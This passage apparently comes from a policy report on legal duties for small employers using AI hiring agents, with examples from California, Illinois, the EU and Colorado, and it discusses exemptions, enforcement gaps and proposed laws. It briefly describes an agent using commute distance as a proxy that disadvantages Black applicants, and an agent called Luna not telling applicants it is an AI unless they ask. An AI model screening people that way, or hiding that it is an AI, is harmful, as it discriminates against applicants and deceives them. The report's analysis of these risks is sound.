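A bicycle workshop with 12 employees advertises for a mechanic in December 2026. Its AI agent scores 80 applications and shows the owner the eight that scored highest.

| | California | Illinois | EU member state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tell applicants** | Nothing specific about AI, but how to request an accommodation if the form screens by schedule | That the workshop uses AI in hiring | How it uses their data, including any solely automated decisions; from December 2027, that AI helps to decide |
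| **Keep** | Applications, scores and criteria for four years | No period specific to AI; two years at the very least | Personal data only as long as needed; from December 2027, logs for at least six months |
| **Check** | Whether the agent screens out protected groups without good reason | The same, and that it does not use ZIP codes as a stand-in | Whether a person really reviews rejections; from December 2027, also the system's instructions, input data and performance |

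With 12 employees, the American workshop is too small to be covered by Title VII or the federal disability and age discrimination laws, but in California it would still have to comply with the state's discrimination law. If the agent asks whether applicants can work every Saturday and rejects those who can't, it could exclude people whose religion forbids Saturday work. The workshop would need to show that Saturday work is necessary for the job, and the form would need to let applicants ask for an exception. Owners can easily miss this rule because they often think of availability as a neutral question.

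The Illinois workshop should check whether its agent favors local applicants. An agent told to find someone punctual may treat a short commute as a sign of punctuality and give lower scores to people from distant neighborhoods. If those neighborhoods are mostly Black, the workshop may be discriminating even though nobody mentioned race. It can ask whether applicants can start at 7 a.m. instead of using their addresses. The two-year minimum for keeping records is based on the time applicants have to file a charge, but keeping them for the four years in the early draft rules would be safer. If the agent also analyzes recorded video interviews, an older Illinois law requires the workshop to explain how the AI works and get applicants' consent first.

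In the EU, the workshop's main problem today is that its agent rejected 72 applicants whom no person considered, because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts such decisions. Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required makers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that interviews by phone therefore could not wait, as Luna did, for applicants to ask. The Act has banned most AI that infers emotions at work since February 2025, which rules out scoring a candidate's enthusiasm from their facial expression.

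If the workshop were in Colorado, the state's law on automated decision-making technology would entitle the 72 rejected applicants to explanations from January. The owner could put most of the explanation into a standard rejection email. If one applicant in 20 asked for a review and each review took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 40 minutes for the whole vacancy. The reviewer would also need some training first.

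### Whether small employers should be exempt

The case for exemptions starts with fixed costs. A $15,000 bias audit adds $50 to the cost of each hire at a company that hires 300 people a year, but $5,000 at a firm that hires three. The EU accepts a version of this argument. The preamble to its 2026 regulation says that most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and that the original duty to ensure AI literacy particularly burdened smaller ones. It refers to data on that burden but gives no figures.

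A bias audit also gives a small firm less value for its money, because the firm has too few applicants for the audit to distinguish bias from chance. However, New York City lets an employer that has never used a tool rely on an audit of other employers' data.

One argument against exempting small employers is that a rejected applicant loses the same wage whatever the employer's size. Businesses with fewer than 20 employees make up nearly nine in ten American employers, although they employ only about one worker in six, according to the Census Bureau. Applicants for kitchen or shop work may find few larger employers to apply to. Workers in small firms also have fewer ways to get a mistake corrected, because there is usually no personnel department or union representative to approach.

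Cost is a strong reason to exempt small employers from audits, but not from notices. An employer can tell applicants in one sentence that an AI will score them, and the time needed to review decisions is proportional to their number. A sensible law could make vendors pay for testing and require every employer, however small, to provide notice and human review. Colorado's law comes fairly close, but it does not require vendors to test for bias.

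Lawmakers could also base exemptions on the number of people affected instead of the number of employees. A California bill from 2023, AB 331, would have exempted employers with fewer than 25 employees from its main duties unless their tools affected more than 999 people a year. The bicycle workshop's agent, which scores 80 applications per vacancy, would exceed that limit only if the workshop had at least 13 vacancies a year. A 12-person recruitment agency could exceed it in a week. The bill failed, but its threshold suits AI agents much better than one based on headcount alone.

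### What happens when nobody checks

New York City's law is the only one of the five with a long enough record to judge. In a study that Lucas Wright and colleagues published in 2024, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not apply because a person had a role in the decision, but an applicant cannot tell from the website why the documents are missing.

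The state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Its own review of 32 companies found one case of noncompliance, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Relying on complaints works badly here because applicants who never received a notice do not know they have a reason to complain.

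Colorado may have a similar enforcement problem. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the new law in the first fiscal year, based on an estimate that the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and employers generally get 60 days to correct a violation first. A small firm that posts no notice is unlikely to hear from the state soon. In California and Illinois, by contrast, a rejected applicant can bring a discrimination claim, so owners have more reason to keep good records.

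### Proposals that would change the duties

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a professor of law at Oxford, argues that existing laws leave most workers exposed. The Platform Work Directive covers only platforms, discrimination law applies after the harm is done, and the AI Act is product safety law that gives individuals few meaningful rights. His policy blueprint, *Regulating AI at Work*, sets out eight options, none of which exempts small employers. They include limits on monitoring, a ban on automated dismissal in all circumstances, and a right to have a decision corrected if its facts or reasons were wrong.

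For a firm with 12 staff, these options differ greatly in how much work they require. Complying with the ban on automated dismissal would take a few hours a year, since such a firm rarely dismisses anyone. The right to a correction would take time only when someone used it. But the blueprint would also require an annual impact assessment, with a public version, and notices covering up to 11 topics at several points in the employment relationship. A small firm could reasonably ask for a standard form for these documents, or for the vendor to supply most of the answers.

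The proposed No Robot Bosses Act would stop US employers from relying exclusively on an automated system for employment decisions. According to a summary from the office of Rep. Bonamici, one of the bill's sponsors (*No Robot Bosses Act of 2025*, 2025), employers would also have to test systems for bias before and during use, train the people who operate them and disclose the data involved. The summary mentions no minimum employer size. It also calls for "independent, human oversight", which is hard to arrange in a business where the owner writes the agent's instructions and is the only manager. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

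Unlike Congress, California's legislature passed a bill, SB 7, in 2025. It would have required written notice to workers and barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that the notice requirements would cover even innocuous tools. That objection has some merit when a café uses scheduling software, but much less when its AI agent recommends dismissals. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced a revised version, SB 947, in early 2026.

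The EU may extend rules like those for platforms to ordinary employers. In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would require a person to make all decisions on hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline. The Commission included the subject in its consultations on a planned Quality Jobs Act. Under such a law, staff at the restaurant in Utrecht would no longer have weaker protection from an AI manager than the couriers who collect its takeaway orders.
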